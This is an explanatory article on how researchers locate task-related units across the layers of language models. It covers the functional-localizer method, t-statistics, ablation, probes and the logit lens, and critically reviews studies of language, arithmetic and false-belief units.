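# Where task-related activity sits across the layers of language models, and why some of it concentrates late

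## What layers and units are, and how a task is located in depth

A transformer language model, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, predicts the next word of a text by passing the text through a stack of processing stages called layers. Small models have twenty or thirty layers, and large ones have eighty or more. Researchers ask which layers contain the activity tied to a given ability, much as neuroscientists ask which patch of cortex responds to faces. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) searched open models for units (single numbers in a model's internal state) that respond differently when a text calls for reasoning about other minds. They found that units responding to communicative intent, such as a speaker's intent to deceive or be ironic, cluster in the last layers, while units responding to other people's beliefs are in the middle and late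 layers.

That seems odd, because irony and false belief both require a reader to work out what someone else is thinking, and psychologists class both under theory of mind, the attribution of beliefs, desires and other mental states to oneself and others. The last layers are also where a model converts its internal state into a next word. Activity there may reflect interpreting what a speaker meant, or only preparing an answer after earlier layers have done the interpreting. Outside researchers can run such searches only on models whose weights are public, so the maps cover mostly open models from 2023 to 2025, which are weaker than the leading systems of late 2026.

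### Tokens, layers and units

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. In LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector for each token, to which every layer adds its output. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small neural network) processes each token's vector separately. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out the arithmetic for the common design. If h(l) is the stream as it enters layer l, the attention part computes a vector a(l) from h(l), the MLP computes a vector m(l) from the sum of the two, and the stream leaves the layer as

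h(l + 1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

In some models the two parts run in parallel, but both still add to the stream. After the last layer, an output step rescales the vector, multiplies it by a matrix to get one score for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Because layers only add to the stream, whatever layer 12 writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A number that differs between ironic and literal texts after layer 25 may therefore differ only because of what layer 12 wrote. A map of activity is easy to misread because it shows what the stream contains at each depth but doesn't show which layer put it there.

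A unit is one coordinate of the residual stream, read after one layer. The same coordinate read after the next layer counts as another unit. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) counts units this way, which gives LLaMA-3-8B 131,072 units (32 layers times 4,096 coordinates). This definition is used partly for convenience. A model may well store a property along a direction that mixes hundreds of coordinates, so that no single unit carries much of it. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) lists this as one limitation of its search for units that respond to grammar.

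Models also differ in their number of layers, so raw layer numbers are of little use for comparing them. Layer 20 is nearly the last in Falcon3-3B, which has 22 layers, but comes before the middle of GPT2-XL, which has 48. Its relative depth, the layer's position divided by the number of layers, is 0.91 in Falcon3-3B and 0.42 in GPT2-XL. "Late layers" means roughly the last third of a model's layers, and "last layers" means the final few before the output.

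### The functional localizer, step by step

The standard method for finding task-related units comes from brain imaging. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks activity in small volumes of brain tissue called voxels. The voxels that respond to language are not in exactly the same place in every person, so neuroscientists define a region by its response. A participant reads sentences and lists of non-words, and the voxels that respond more to the sentences make up that participant's language network. Such a set of target and control texts is called a functional localizer. The usual localizer for theory of mind compares responses to stories about a false belief with responses to stories about an out-of-date photograph, map or sign. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave the same materials to language models and compared units instead of voxels.

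The first step is to choose target and control texts. In one target story from Tsvilodub and colleagues, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out running, and the question is where Tom will look. In a control text, a printed bus schedule goes out of date when the agency changes a departure time, and the question is what the printed schedule shows. Both require the reader to keep an outdated record apart from the current facts, but only in the story about the keys is that record a person's belief. The texts need to match closely in other respects, because if personal names are more common in the target stories, the later statistics cannot show whether a unit responds to false beliefs or to names. For their texts about economic games, Tsvilodub and colleagues used the same story word for word in both conditions and changed only the question.

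Researchers then run every text through the model and store the value of every unit. Each token has its own stream, so a unit has one value per token, and they need a rule for reducing these to one value per text. Last-token reading keeps only the value at the last token before the answer, while averaged reading takes the mean over all tokens.

Each unit now has two lists of values, one from the target texts and one from the control texts, and Welch's t-test measures how far apart the lists are relative to their scatter. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, give the statistic for a single unit:

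t = (M₁ − M₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

M₁ and M₂ are the unit's mean values over the target and control texts, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of texts. With the same means and standard deviations, t is larger when there are more texts. Suppose a unit has a mean of 2.0 on target texts and 1.2 on control texts, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. With 100 texts per condition, the denominator is √0.02, or 0.141, and t is about 5.7. With 10 texts per condition, the denominator is √0.2, or 0.447, and t is about 1.8, below the roughly 2.1 needed for significance at the usual 5% level with samples this small. Both sample sizes occur in practice. AlKhamissi and colleagues used 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words for language but only 10 stories of each kind for theory of mind, which is enough for human scanner studies. Tsvilodub and colleagues had GPT-5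 write 100 new texts for each condition.

Multiplying all of a unit's values by ten leaves t unchanged, so the growth of the residual stream with depth does not by itself favour late layers. But unrelated variation lowers t. If later layers add such variation to the coordinate in the example, also with a standard deviation of 1, the coordinate's variance doubles and t drops from 5.7 to 4.0, even though the difference of 0.8 remains.

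The final step ranks units from all layers together by t and keeps the top 1%, or about 1,311 units in a model with 131,072. The depth profile is the share of these selected units in each layer. In a model with 32 layers, an even spread would put about 41 selected units, or 3.1%, in each layer. If the last three layers held 600, they would have 46% of the selected units in 9% of the layers, and a study would report the function as late.

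A ranking always returns its 1,311 units, even if the model responds no differently to the two sets of texts. In that case, a test at the 5% level would still pass about 6,550 of the 131,072 units by chance, five times as many as the top 1% contains. With 100 texts per condition, the top 1% would all have an absolute t above roughly 2.6. With 10 texts per condition, the threshold rises to roughly 2.9, so the unit from the example, with a t of 1.8, would rank below the top 1%, behind units that scored higher by chance.

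*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) retells a well-known warning about this from neuroscience. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Some voxels seemed to respond, because the analysis did not correct for the number of tests. The paper reproduces the effect in a language model with random weights, where many measures of activity correlate "significantly" with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences if no correction is made.

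One remedy is a stricter threshold. Dividing the 5% by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction) would raise the required absolute t to about 5.3 with 100 texts per condition, which the unit at 5.7 just clears. Tsvilodub and colleagues require significance with some correction for multiple comparisons, and apply the 1% limit only when more than 1% of units pass. Researchers can also repeat the search on fresh texts. Kryvosheieva and colleagues localized units for 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models, working separately on two halves of each set of 1,000 sentence pairs. The two selections shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon. When the researchers used only grammatical sentences and labelled half of them ungrammatical, the overlap was about 1%, as expected from two random draws. With several hundred texts per set, the method can therefore select largely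 the same units each time, although it would do so equally if the selection reflected a flaw in how the texts were matched.

### Choices that can move a depth profile

Studies that use this method differ in the details, and these differences can shift the measured profile toward earlier or later layers even when the model is the same.

| Study | Texts | Reading | Ranking | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
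| AlKhamissi and colleagues | 240 per set for language, 100 for arithmetic, 10 for false belief | last token for language, averaged for the other two | positive t | top 1% |
| Jamaa and colleagues | 100 per set for arithmetic, 10 for false belief | averaged | signed t | top 1% |
| Kryvosheieva and colleagues | 1,000 sentence pairs per phenomenon | last token | t on absolute activations | top 1%, with 0.5% and 5% as checks |
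| Tsvilodub and colleagues | 100 per condition | last token before the answer | absolute t | 5% significance, then at most the top 1% |

The choice between reading the last token and averaging over all tokens probably has the largest effect. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) explains that in a model that processes text from left to right, only the last token can draw on the whole text, so its vector can serve as a summary. Averaging weights all tokens equally, which dilutes a signal that only a few of them carry. However, an average includes word-level cues from the first layer on, while the last token needs some layers of attention to collect what the rest of the text contains. Averaging should therefore favour early layers.

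The evidence mostly fits, though it comes from classifiers, not localizers. *Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) looked for the layer where a simple classifier did best in each of 25 models. When the classifier read an average over the tokens, the best layer was early in 61.1% of runs. When it read only the summary token that some models place at the start of a text, the best layer was late in 66.8%. Most of these are small encoder models, which process text in both directions, so the figures do not transfer directly to chatbots. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (Yao, Anand and colleagues, 2026) separated rhetorical from information-seeking questions in two larger left-to-right models. With its simplest classifier, the average and the last token worked about equally well in early layers, and the last token generally worked better in later ones.

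*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) studied how well a concept remains recoverable under suppression. It found a brief effect in early layers when reading only the last token, and an effect across nearly the whole stack when averaging over tokens. The choice of reading changes the profile in each case, though the direction of the shift seems to depend on the task. AlKhamissi and colleagues averaged over tokens for false belief and Tsvilodub and colleagues did not, so a disagreement between their belief maps need not reflect a difference between the models.

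The sign of t also matters. Jamaa and colleagues rank units by signed t, so a unit whose value falls on target texts lands at the bottom of their list. Ranking by absolute t can still select it. Kryvosheieva and colleagues instead take the absolute value of the activations before the test. A unit that goes from −1.2 on control texts to −2.0 on target texts then counts as more active, and a unit that goes from −1 to +1 with equal scatter counts as unchanged. If values on target texts mostly rise in some layers and mostly fall in others, these methods will produce different layer profiles from the same recordings.

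Selecting a fixed percentage of units can hide a broad but moderate response. If several thousand units in the middle layers reached a t of 4 and 1,311 units in the last layers reached 6, the top 1% would lie entirely in the last layers, while a 5% significance test would include both groups. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found the same patterns when they repeated their main analyses with the top 0.5% and the top 5%. This is reassuring, but those patterns concern how much sets of units overlap, not which layers the units are in.

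*A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) goes further and selects the top 5% of units within each attention and MLP part separately, arguing that a whole layer's output obscures which part was responsible. That concern is fair, but taking a fixed share from every part spreads the selected units evenly across layers, so counting them cannot show where in depth a task is located.

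Tsvilodub and colleagues also tried a stricter score, the lowest t-statistic across all pairings of a target set with a control set. Their belief texts include two kinds of target and four kinds of control, which makes eight pairings. A unit that responds to any description of people should score low, because some of the control texts also describe people.

### Ablation, probes and the logit lens

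A large t establishes that a unit's activity differs between two sets of texts. It doesn't establish that someone could use a layer's activity to tell which kind of text a new one is. Even if they could, the model might not use the difference to produce its answer. Suppose the ironic stories in a target set tend to contain words of praise. A unit that tracks praise will get a high t, and a classifier could use that unit to sort similar new stories, but the model might use something else to answer questions about irony.

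Researchers use ablation to test whether a model needs the selected units for a task. They switch the units off, usually by setting them to zero, and measure how far accuracy on the task falls. Damage to any 1% of a model may hurt it, so they compare this fall with the fall from switching off other units. AlKhamissi and colleagues use random units for the comparison, and Tsvilodub and colleagues use an equal number of units with the smallest absolute t. A much larger fall for the selected units is good evidence that the model depends on something in them. It does not show that they serve only that task, since switching off units needed for basic grammar would also lower accuracy.

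The effect of replacing a unit's activity also depends on the replacement value. The unit in the worked example averages 2.0 on one set of texts and 1.2 on the other. Setting it to zero erases this difference but also pushes the unit one or two standard deviations below its usual value. Setting it to its overall mean of 1.6 erases only the difference. Kryvosheieva and colleagues ran both versions. With either replacement, a null result is weak evidence because other pathways may carry the same information and compensate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* discusses this problem at length.

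A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a layer's activity. For their simplest probe, which needs hardly any training, Yao and colleagues subtract the average vector of the informational questions from that of the rhetorical ones, then score each new text by the inner product of its vector with this difference. Their other probes adjust a weight for every coordinate to separate the two classes as well as possible. Because a probe pools many coordinates, it can detect differences that a localizer misses. If each of 4,096 coordinates differs between conditions by a tenth of a standard deviation, then with 100 texts per condition the expected t of each is about 0.7, and none stands out. But if the coordinates vary independently, their sum differs between conditions by 6.4 standard deviations, enough to separate them almost perfectly.

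Probes detect encoded information whether or not the model uses it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a probe that classifies the sentiment of film reviews with some success from a network with random weights. This is possible because random layers scramble the input words without destroying the information in them. A probe's score at layer 20 therefore means little unless it is compared with the score from the same layer of an untrained model, or from the input itself.

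The logit lens uses the model's own output step in place of a trained classifier. Researchers take the residual stream after an intermediate layer, skip the remaining layers, and apply the final rescaling and the output matrix. This gives the next-token prediction at that depth. Csordás and colleagues do this layer by layer in Llama 3.1 70B and compare each intermediate prediction with the final one. They measure the overlap between their five most probable tokens and the KL divergence, which expresses how far apart two probability distributions are. For a question about a speaker's intent, the lens would show the depth at which "ironic" overtakes "literal" as the next word. But a layer may hold everything needed to recognize irony in a form that the output matrix does not translate into "ironic". The word then appears only after later layers have converted that information, so recognition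 may occur much earlier than the logit lens shows.

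## First maps of language, arithmetic and false-belief units across layers

AlKhamissi and colleagues mapped language units in 18 open models, released between 2019 and 2024 and none larger than 13 billion parameters. In all ten models where they tested it, a small set of units proved vital for language. They also tried two other localizers from brain imaging, one for hard arithmetic and one for reasoning about other people's beliefs, but these gave much less consistent results. Unlike the language and arithmetic units, which clustered in certain layers, the false-belief units were spread across the layers.

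### What the models read

For language, the 240 target texts were 12-word sentences, such as one beginning "to the directors the problem appeared", and the 240 control texts were strings of 12 invented words, such as "ot momp vo detlerence". Tokenizers split invented words into several pieces, so the researchers cut every text to at most 12 tokens to make the lengths similar. As a result, the last token of a control text often falls partway through the string, perhaps inside a word. The language localizer uses only the last token, so a unit that merely responds to the end of a familiar word could score well.

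A second experiment makes it unlikely that the selected units simply detect familiar words. The researchers gave ten models new sentences, scrambled lists of real words, grammatical sentences with invented content words, and scrambled lists of invented words. Human language areas respond most to the real sentences, less to the scrambled real words and the sentences with invented words, and least to the scrambled invented words. The selected units had a similar pattern on average, whereas units that detected only familiar words would respond as much to a word list as to a sentence. The selected units also responded more to language than to equations, C++ code or random characters.

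The arithmetic localizer comes from research on the brain's multiple demand network, a set of regions that respond more strongly as a task gets harder. It has 100 hard problems, which involve adding or subtracting two numbers between 100 and 200 (151 + 192), and 100 easy ones, which use numbers from 1 to 20 (7 + 15). Each prompt contains a problem followed by its correct answer, and a unit's activity is averaged over both. The hard problems also use larger numbers, so a unit that tracks a number's size or length could rank as high as one involved in calculation.

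The false-belief localizer has ten target and ten control stories. In one target story, the Garcia family leaves a game tied at 3–3 because of rain, and the game resumes and ends 5–3 while they are on the subway. The model then reads the statement that they arrive home believing the score is 5–3, followed by the options "True" and "False" and the correct answer. In one control story, books from the early 1900s describe a rich country, which a plague then ruins, and the statement concerns what the novels of that time portray. The two texts differ in far more than the presence of a belief, since one is about a family and a ball game and the other is about an economy. Such differences might cancel out over hundreds of stories, but they are unlikely to with only ten of each type.

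### Where the selected units are

AlKhamissi and colleagues describe the false-belief units as more distributed across layers than the language and arithmetic units, but they don't report the size of the difference or test it.

Even a clear cluster can overstate how many different coordinates respond. A coordinate that separates sentences from non-words after layer 15 will often still do so after layers 16 and 17, and so count as three units. A cluster of 300 units in five neighbouring layers could be 300 different coordinates or the same 60 counted five times.

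The researchers also computed a language selectivity index for each layer of all 18 models. They added up 1 − p for the units with a p-value below 0.05, after correcting for the number of tests, and divided by the number of units in the layer. Each qualifying unit adds between 0.95 and 1, so the index is very close to the share of the layer's units that respond differently to sentences and non-words. It measures how widespread the response is, while the top 1% shows where it is strongest. They report the index only for language. It would have been more useful for false belief, where it could have distinguished a real response across many layers from a selection based mostly on chance differences.

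The language profile stays similar after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The 18 models include exact before-and-after pairs for LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B, Mistral-7B and Falcon-7B. This similarity suggests that the language clusters are not involved in answering questions, since instruction tuning would probably have moved them if they were. The language texts also contain no questions, so the clusters cannot come from preparing an answer to one. They could still partly reflect the choice of a next word, because sentences and strings of non-words have very different likely continuations.

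### Removing the language units

The ablation results for language are strong. The scores below are averages over three benchmarks: SyntaxGym and BLiMP, which mainly test grammar, and GLUE, which tests language understanding more broadly. The random column is an average over three random draws.

| Model | Intact | Top 0.125% of language units off | Top 1% of language units off | Random 1% off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
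| GPT2-Large | 69.2 | 61.0 | 49.0 | 67.9 |
| GPT2-XL | 71.0 | 68.9 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| Gemma-2B | 69.7 | 45.4 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| Gemma-7B | 74.8 | 54.2 | 41.5 | 72.7 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct | 77.7 | 54.9 | 41.0 | 76.0 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 72.4 | 51.6 | 40.4 | 70.9 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 75.8 | 69.3 | 36.9 | 72.9 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 75.4 | 55.9 | 76.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 76.0 | 64.3 | 45.1 | 74.9 |
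| Falcon-7B | 69.6 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 69.1 |

Removing the top 1% of language units lowered the mean score across the ten models from 73.3 to 44.8, while removing random units lowered it only to 70.9. On BLiMP, where the model chooses between two nearly identical sentences and guessing gives 50%, four models scored within four points of guessing after losing their top language units. LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct still scored 67%, but it could no longer write coherently and continued "The quick brown fox" with "of An O of An O of".

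The number of units that must be zeroed to impair performance varies widely between models. Zeroing the selected 0.125% of units lowers performance by 24 points in Gemma-2B (46 units) but by less than two points in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct (163 units). Gemma-2B also loses the most performance when random units are zeroed, so it may simply be more fragile than the other models. Zeroing can also do damage regardless of what the units do.

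The damage was uneven across tasks too. Within GLUE, performance fell much more on judging whether a sentence is acceptable and whether a review is positive than on two of the inference tests. This unevenness does not show that the units are specific to language. People with damage to the brain's language areas can often still calculate and reason about beliefs, but a language model receives every problem as text and, as the researchers point out, fails at everything if it cannot understand its input.

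The selected units also do not hold all of the information about language. AlKhamissi and colleagues used different sets of units to predict brain activity in people reading the same sentences. Language units did better than random ones only when the sets were small, up to 0.0625% of the model's units on one data set and 0.25% on the other. With 1% of the units, random sets did about as well. A cluster in the depth profile therefore shows where units respond most strongly to the contrast, but much of the information is available elsewhere.

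### Arithmetic and false belief, model by model

The researchers used MATH for arithmetic, a set of 4,914 mathematics questions at five levels of difficulty, here with four answer options each. They used ToMi for false belief, a set of questions about computer-generated stories in which someone moves an object. In 231 questions a character missed the move and has a false belief about where the object is, and in 389 the character saw it. All ten models were instruction-tuned. The table gives accuracy in percent. Each ablation turned off 1% of units.

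| Model | MATH, intact | Arithmetic units off | Random off | False belief, intact | Belief units off | Random off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 40.3 | 32.1 | 41.6 | 50.7 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 37.8 | 35.7 | 36.0 | 81.0 | 64.5 | 76.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.3 | 33.1 | 34.0 | 79.2 | 64.1 | 69.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 28.0 | 28.5 | 26.9 | 23.8 | 20.8 | 32.5 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 29.4 | 25.5 | 28.7 | 63.6 | 49.4 | 59.9 |
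| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 34.3 | 33.1 | 34.0 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 16.9 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 36.7 | 32.9 | 35.5 | 78.8 | 62.8 | 72.9 |
| Falcon-7B | 24.8 | 25.8 | 25.1 | 50.2 | 49.8 | 52.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.5 | 56.4 | 55.9 | 97.8 | 93.5 | 92.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.8 | 39.8 | 39.4 | 81.8 | 77.1 | 46.9 |

If the arithmetic units form a counterpart to the multiple demand network, removing them should hurt more as problems get harder. AlKhamissi and colleagues report this pattern in LLaMA-2-13B, Gemma-1.1-7B and Phi-3.5-Mini, but their scores show only that removing the arithmetic units does more harm overall than removing random ones. The harm does not grow steadily with difficulty. Phi-3.5-Mini loses 14.0 points on the easiest level and 4.6 on the hardest, perhaps partly because its intact score on the hardest level, 31.9, is not far above the 25 expected from guessing. In the other seven models, removing the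 arithmetic units does either about as much harm as removing random ones or no harm at all.

A model that always names the object's actual location gets every true-belief question right and every false-belief question wrong. LLaMA-3.2-3B comes close to this, with 92.8% on true-belief questions and 10.0% on false-belief ones. Averaged over the two kinds of question, LLaMA-3.2-3B, LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B score between 48% and 52%, no better than guessing. These models show no sign of tracking beliefs on this test, so ablation cannot reveal which units they need to do so.

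Four models fit the idea of specialized belief units. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Gemma-1.1-7B, removing the selected units lowers false-belief accuracy by 14 to 16 points, compared with 4 to 10 for random units, and changes true-belief accuracy by less than 4 points. The pattern is clearest in Mistral-7B with 2% of units off. Its false-belief accuracy drops from 79.2% to 40.3%, compared with 66.7% when random units are off, while its true-belief accuracy rises from 65.8% to 72.0%. This would be expected if the model no longer tracks what the character missed and answers with the object's actual location. But a shift toward the location mentioned last in the story would produce the same numbers.

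The result for LLaMA-2-13B is less convincing than its false-belief scores suggest. Averaged over both kinds of question, the model scores 59.6 with the belief units ablated and 59.0 with random units ablated. Ablating random units did as much damage overall, but the damage was spread more evenly across the two kinds of question.

In the remaining models, ablating the belief units does no more harm than ablating random ones. Phi-3.5-Mini falls to 17.8% on false-belief questions in both cases, while its true-belief score rises above 96%, so almost any damage seems to push it toward naming the actual location. Qwen2.5-3B loses 35 points when random units are ablated and only 5 when its supposed belief units are. A follow-up by Jamaa and colleagues, which tested models of up to 90 billion parameters on the same stories, casts further doubt on the causal role of such units.

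### Why the false-belief profile might be flat

AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the small number of stories is one cause of the spread of the belief units. To see how this could happen, suppose a model has 131,072 units, of which 2,621 respond to false beliefs, all in the middle third of the layers. Suppose also that each of these differs between the two sets of stories by 0.8 standard deviations, that no other unit responds, and that the units vary independently. With 100 stories per set, practically all of the top 1% of units would come from the responsive group. With ten per set, only about 500 of the 1,311 selected units would. The other 800 or so would be selected because of chance differences and would come from all layers, so the middle third would hold about 58% of the selected units instead of all of them.

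A weaker response makes the problem worse. If the difference were only 0.4 standard deviations, the middle third would hold about 90% of the selected units with 100 stories but about 40% with ten. An even spread would put 33% there, so with ten stories a real cluster of that kind would look flat in practice.

The response to beliefs may well be weak. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) applied similar contrasts to a model trained to group units with related functions into brain-like regions. Its arithmetic region separated multi-step arithmetic problems from narrative questions that need little calculation, with a d′ (the gap between two conditions in standard deviations) of 0.54. For the region selective for thinking about other minds, d′ was only 0.15.

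Averaging over tokens is another possible cause, but it can't be enough on its own, because the arithmetic localizer also averages and its units cluster. Arithmetic prompts are short, though, and much of their text is the numbers that distinguish hard problems from easy ones. A false-belief prompt opens with 29 words of instructions copied from the scanner experiment, including which button to press, and the story about the Garcia family adds 38 more before the question. Only a few of those words are about the family missing the end of the game. The instructions produce the same vectors every time, but they make up a larger share of the average when the story is short, which adds variation unrelated to beliefs.

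Averaging could also flatten the profile by picking up differences in vocabulary. If the target stories mention people more often, some coordinates will differ from the first layer on and may keep that difference through the last. In a model with 32 layers, 41 such coordinates would fill the entire top 1% with the same number of units in every layer, producing a flat profile unrelated to reasoning about beliefs.

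Tsvilodub and colleagues, who found belief units in the middle and late layers, also attribute the weak earlier results to the very small set of stories. But they increased the number of stories to 100 per condition and also read only the last token, so their map does not show which change made the difference. Running the arithmetic localizer on only ten problems per set would be an easy check. If its clusters disappeared, the small number of texts would be enough to explain a flat profile.

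It is also possible that these models have no compact set of belief units. When AlKhamissi and colleagues discuss the uneven ablation results, they similarly suggest that such systems may emerge more sparsely or be harder to identify, but they do not offer this as a reason for the flat profile.

Evidence from larger models counts against it, at least for social reasoning in general. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) studied six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, using pairs of nearly identical problems with different correct answers. To estimate how much each MLP neuron contributed to the answer, the study multiplied the change in the neuron's activity between the two problems by the answer's sensitivity to that neuron. The top 0.1% of neurons for social tasks lay mostly in the middle and late layers. The top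 neurons for physical and formal reasoning were largely different ones, but they also lay mostly in those layers. Language neurons were common in early layers as well. Disrupting the top neurons for one social task lowered accuracy on other social tasks by 7.9 points on average, compared with 2.0 points on other kinds of tasks.

This is a modest effect next to the 20.4 points for language, and only one of the nine social tasks is about inferring beliefs. The neurons are also not coordinates of the residual stream, so a compact set of neurons may not appear as a compact set of units. Still, the result makes it less likely that social reasoning is inherently diffuse. Han and colleagues also found that GPT-2, which cannot solve the reasoning tasks, does not have separate sets of neurons for the different kinds of reasoning. By the same logic, we would not expect compact belief units in Falcon-7B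 or LLaMA-3.2-3B, which fail ToMi. But AlKhamissi and colleagues describe the spread for all ten models, including Mistral-7B and Gemma-1.1-7B, which do fairly well on ToMi. For those two models, the most likely explanation is that there were too few stories, and averaging over long prompts probably made the problem worse.

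## Whether removing the selected units harms the task they were selected for

If false-belief units help a model track what people believe, removing them should lower its performance on false-belief questions more than removing other units does. Jamaa and colleagues tested this prediction in August 2025 on more and larger models than AlKhamissi and colleagues had used, and it failed. The choice of control units may explain part of the failure, and so may zeroing the units, which can damage a model for reasons unrelated to the task.

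### Sixteen models and six benchmarks

Jamaa and colleagues tested 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The models had 3 to 90 billion parameters. Jamaa and colleagues used the same ten pairs of stories and the same arithmetic problems as AlKhamissi and colleagues. They zeroed 1% of a model's units at a time, choosing them from the top of the ranking, the bottom, or at random. They drew the random units 15 times per model, whereas AlKhamissi and colleagues made three draws.

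The language models answered 231 false-belief questions from ToMi, 686 from OpenToM and 642 from FanToM. OpenToM's stories are longer than ToMi's and give the characters personalities and intentions. In FanToM, people join and leave a conversation and so miss what others said. The language models were also tested on MATH. The vision-language models answered 540 questions from MathVista, which has mathematics problems with images, and 1,500 from MMStar, which ranges from perception to science.

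Removing the top units did not lower accuracy significantly more than removing the control units on any of the six benchmarks. On MATH, removing the bottom units lowered accuracy significantly more than removing the top or random ones. Jamaa and colleagues also found that removing the top arithmetic units lowered accuracy on all three false-belief tests more than removing the top false-belief units did.

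The last result raises the most doubt about the localizer, because it compares two sets of units selected by the same procedure. If each set supported its own task, removing the false-belief units should have harmed performance on false-belief tests more than removing the other set did.

The lack of a difference between top and random units is weaker evidence. Jamaa and colleagues compared the drops in accuracy with a paired t-test across models. To be significant at the 5% level, the average difference must be about two thirds of the standard deviation of the differences with 11 models, and about one and a quarter standard deviations with 5. The test could therefore easily miss an effect that occurs in only a minority of models. AlKhamissi and colleagues found signs of belief units in four of their ten models. The newer experiment includes only one of those four, LLaMA-3.1-8B, and leaves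 out Mistral-7B, which gave the clearest result. It makes it unlikely that the localizer finds belief units in most models, but it doesn't overturn the result for Mistral-7B.

The two studies also scored answers differently. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the probabilities of the possible answers, so even a badly damaged model still picked one of them. Jamaa and colleagues had the model generate the letter of its answer, so a model that still tracks beliefs but no longer replies with a letter gets the question wrong. This makes general damage more visible, which may hide a smaller effect on belief tracking. Jamaa and colleagues also left out true-belief questions, so a drop in their scores could come from either a loss of belief tracking or a new tendency to name the object's actual location.

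### What the bottom units probably are

In their appendix, Jamaa and colleagues rank units by signed t and take the lowest 1%. These bottom units have clearly higher values on the control texts than on the task texts. Jamaa and colleagues describe them as the units with the lowest activation during the task and find it unexpected that removing them does harm. But a unit that responds equally to both sets of texts has a t near zero and falls in the middle of the ranking. With ten stories of each kind, even if every difference were due to chance, the bottom 1% would have a t below about −2.6, while the 1% of units closest to zero would lie within about 0.013 of it.

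This interpretation is based on the written method, and the code may have ranked units differently. But Jamaa and colleagues note that the score can indicate a preference for the control texts. The confusion may come from the instructions for AlKhamissi and colleagues' software, which label the lowest percentile "least-selective" units.

If this interpretation is right, the bottom arithmetic units have higher values for 7 + 15 than for 151 + 192. Many mathematics problems use small numbers, so such units could plausibly matter on MATH. The bottom false-belief units have higher values for stories about outdated photographs and maps, which also require distinguishing an old record from the current facts.

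Treating a low value as inactivity has a more basic problem. In a brain scan, a weaker signal from a voxel usually means that the tissue is less engaged, but a coordinate of the residual stream can be positive or negative, and its sign is arbitrary in the language models tested here. Flipping the sign of one coordinate in the input vectors and in every matrix that writes to it or reads from it leaves the model's predictions unchanged, but a unit with a t of 5 now has a t of −5 and moves from the top of the ranking to the bottom. Training starts from random weights that are as likely to be positive as negative, so there is no general reason for useful units to end up at the top. Over many models, removing the top units should harm the task about as much as removing the bottom units.

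That also makes it puzzling that removing the bottom units hurt MATH more than removing the top units, though this may be chance. Even if top and bottom units never truly differed, testing six independent benchmarks at the 5% level would produce at least one significant difference about a quarter of the time.

A better control would use units with t-values near zero, as Tsvilodub and colleagues did by choosing the smallest absolute values. Even those units may be important for the task, because a unit that helps a model follow any story will respond equally to stories about beliefs and photographs, and removing it will lower scores on both.

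Random units avoid the problem with signs, and removing the top units did no more damage than removing random ones either. But the random control could do more damage simply because it interferes with more coordinates. Setting a coordinate to zero after layer 12 erases everything the input and the first 12 layers have added to it. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates, a random 1% of units touches about 28% of the coordinates in at least one layer. The top 1% touches far fewer if the same coordinates score highly in neighbouring layers. For example, if the top 1,311 units came in runs of five layers, they would cover only about 262 coordinates, or 6%.

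Neither group matched its random units to the selected units by layer. If most selected units are in late layers and the random ones are spread evenly, a difference in damage may come from the layers the units are in. Researchers could draw control units from the same layers in the same proportions, and copy the runs of neighbouring layers too.

### Zeroing and outlier coordinates

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, object to zeroing as a method. A unit's value is seldom zero in normal use, so zeroing it gives later layers an input unlike any in training. If accuracy then falls, researchers can't tell whether the model needed the information the unit carried or fails because the input is unfamiliar. Replacing the value with its mean does less damage but can still produce unusual combinations of values.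 Hanna and colleagues prefer activation patching, which replaces a value with the one the same component has on a different input.

They also point out that a few outlier neurons have values up to 20 times as large as those of other neurons in the same layer, and that even rounding these values can ruin a model's performance. They suspect that AlKhamissi and colleagues selected such outliers. If so, the collapse after ablation would show how fragile models are rather than where language is located.

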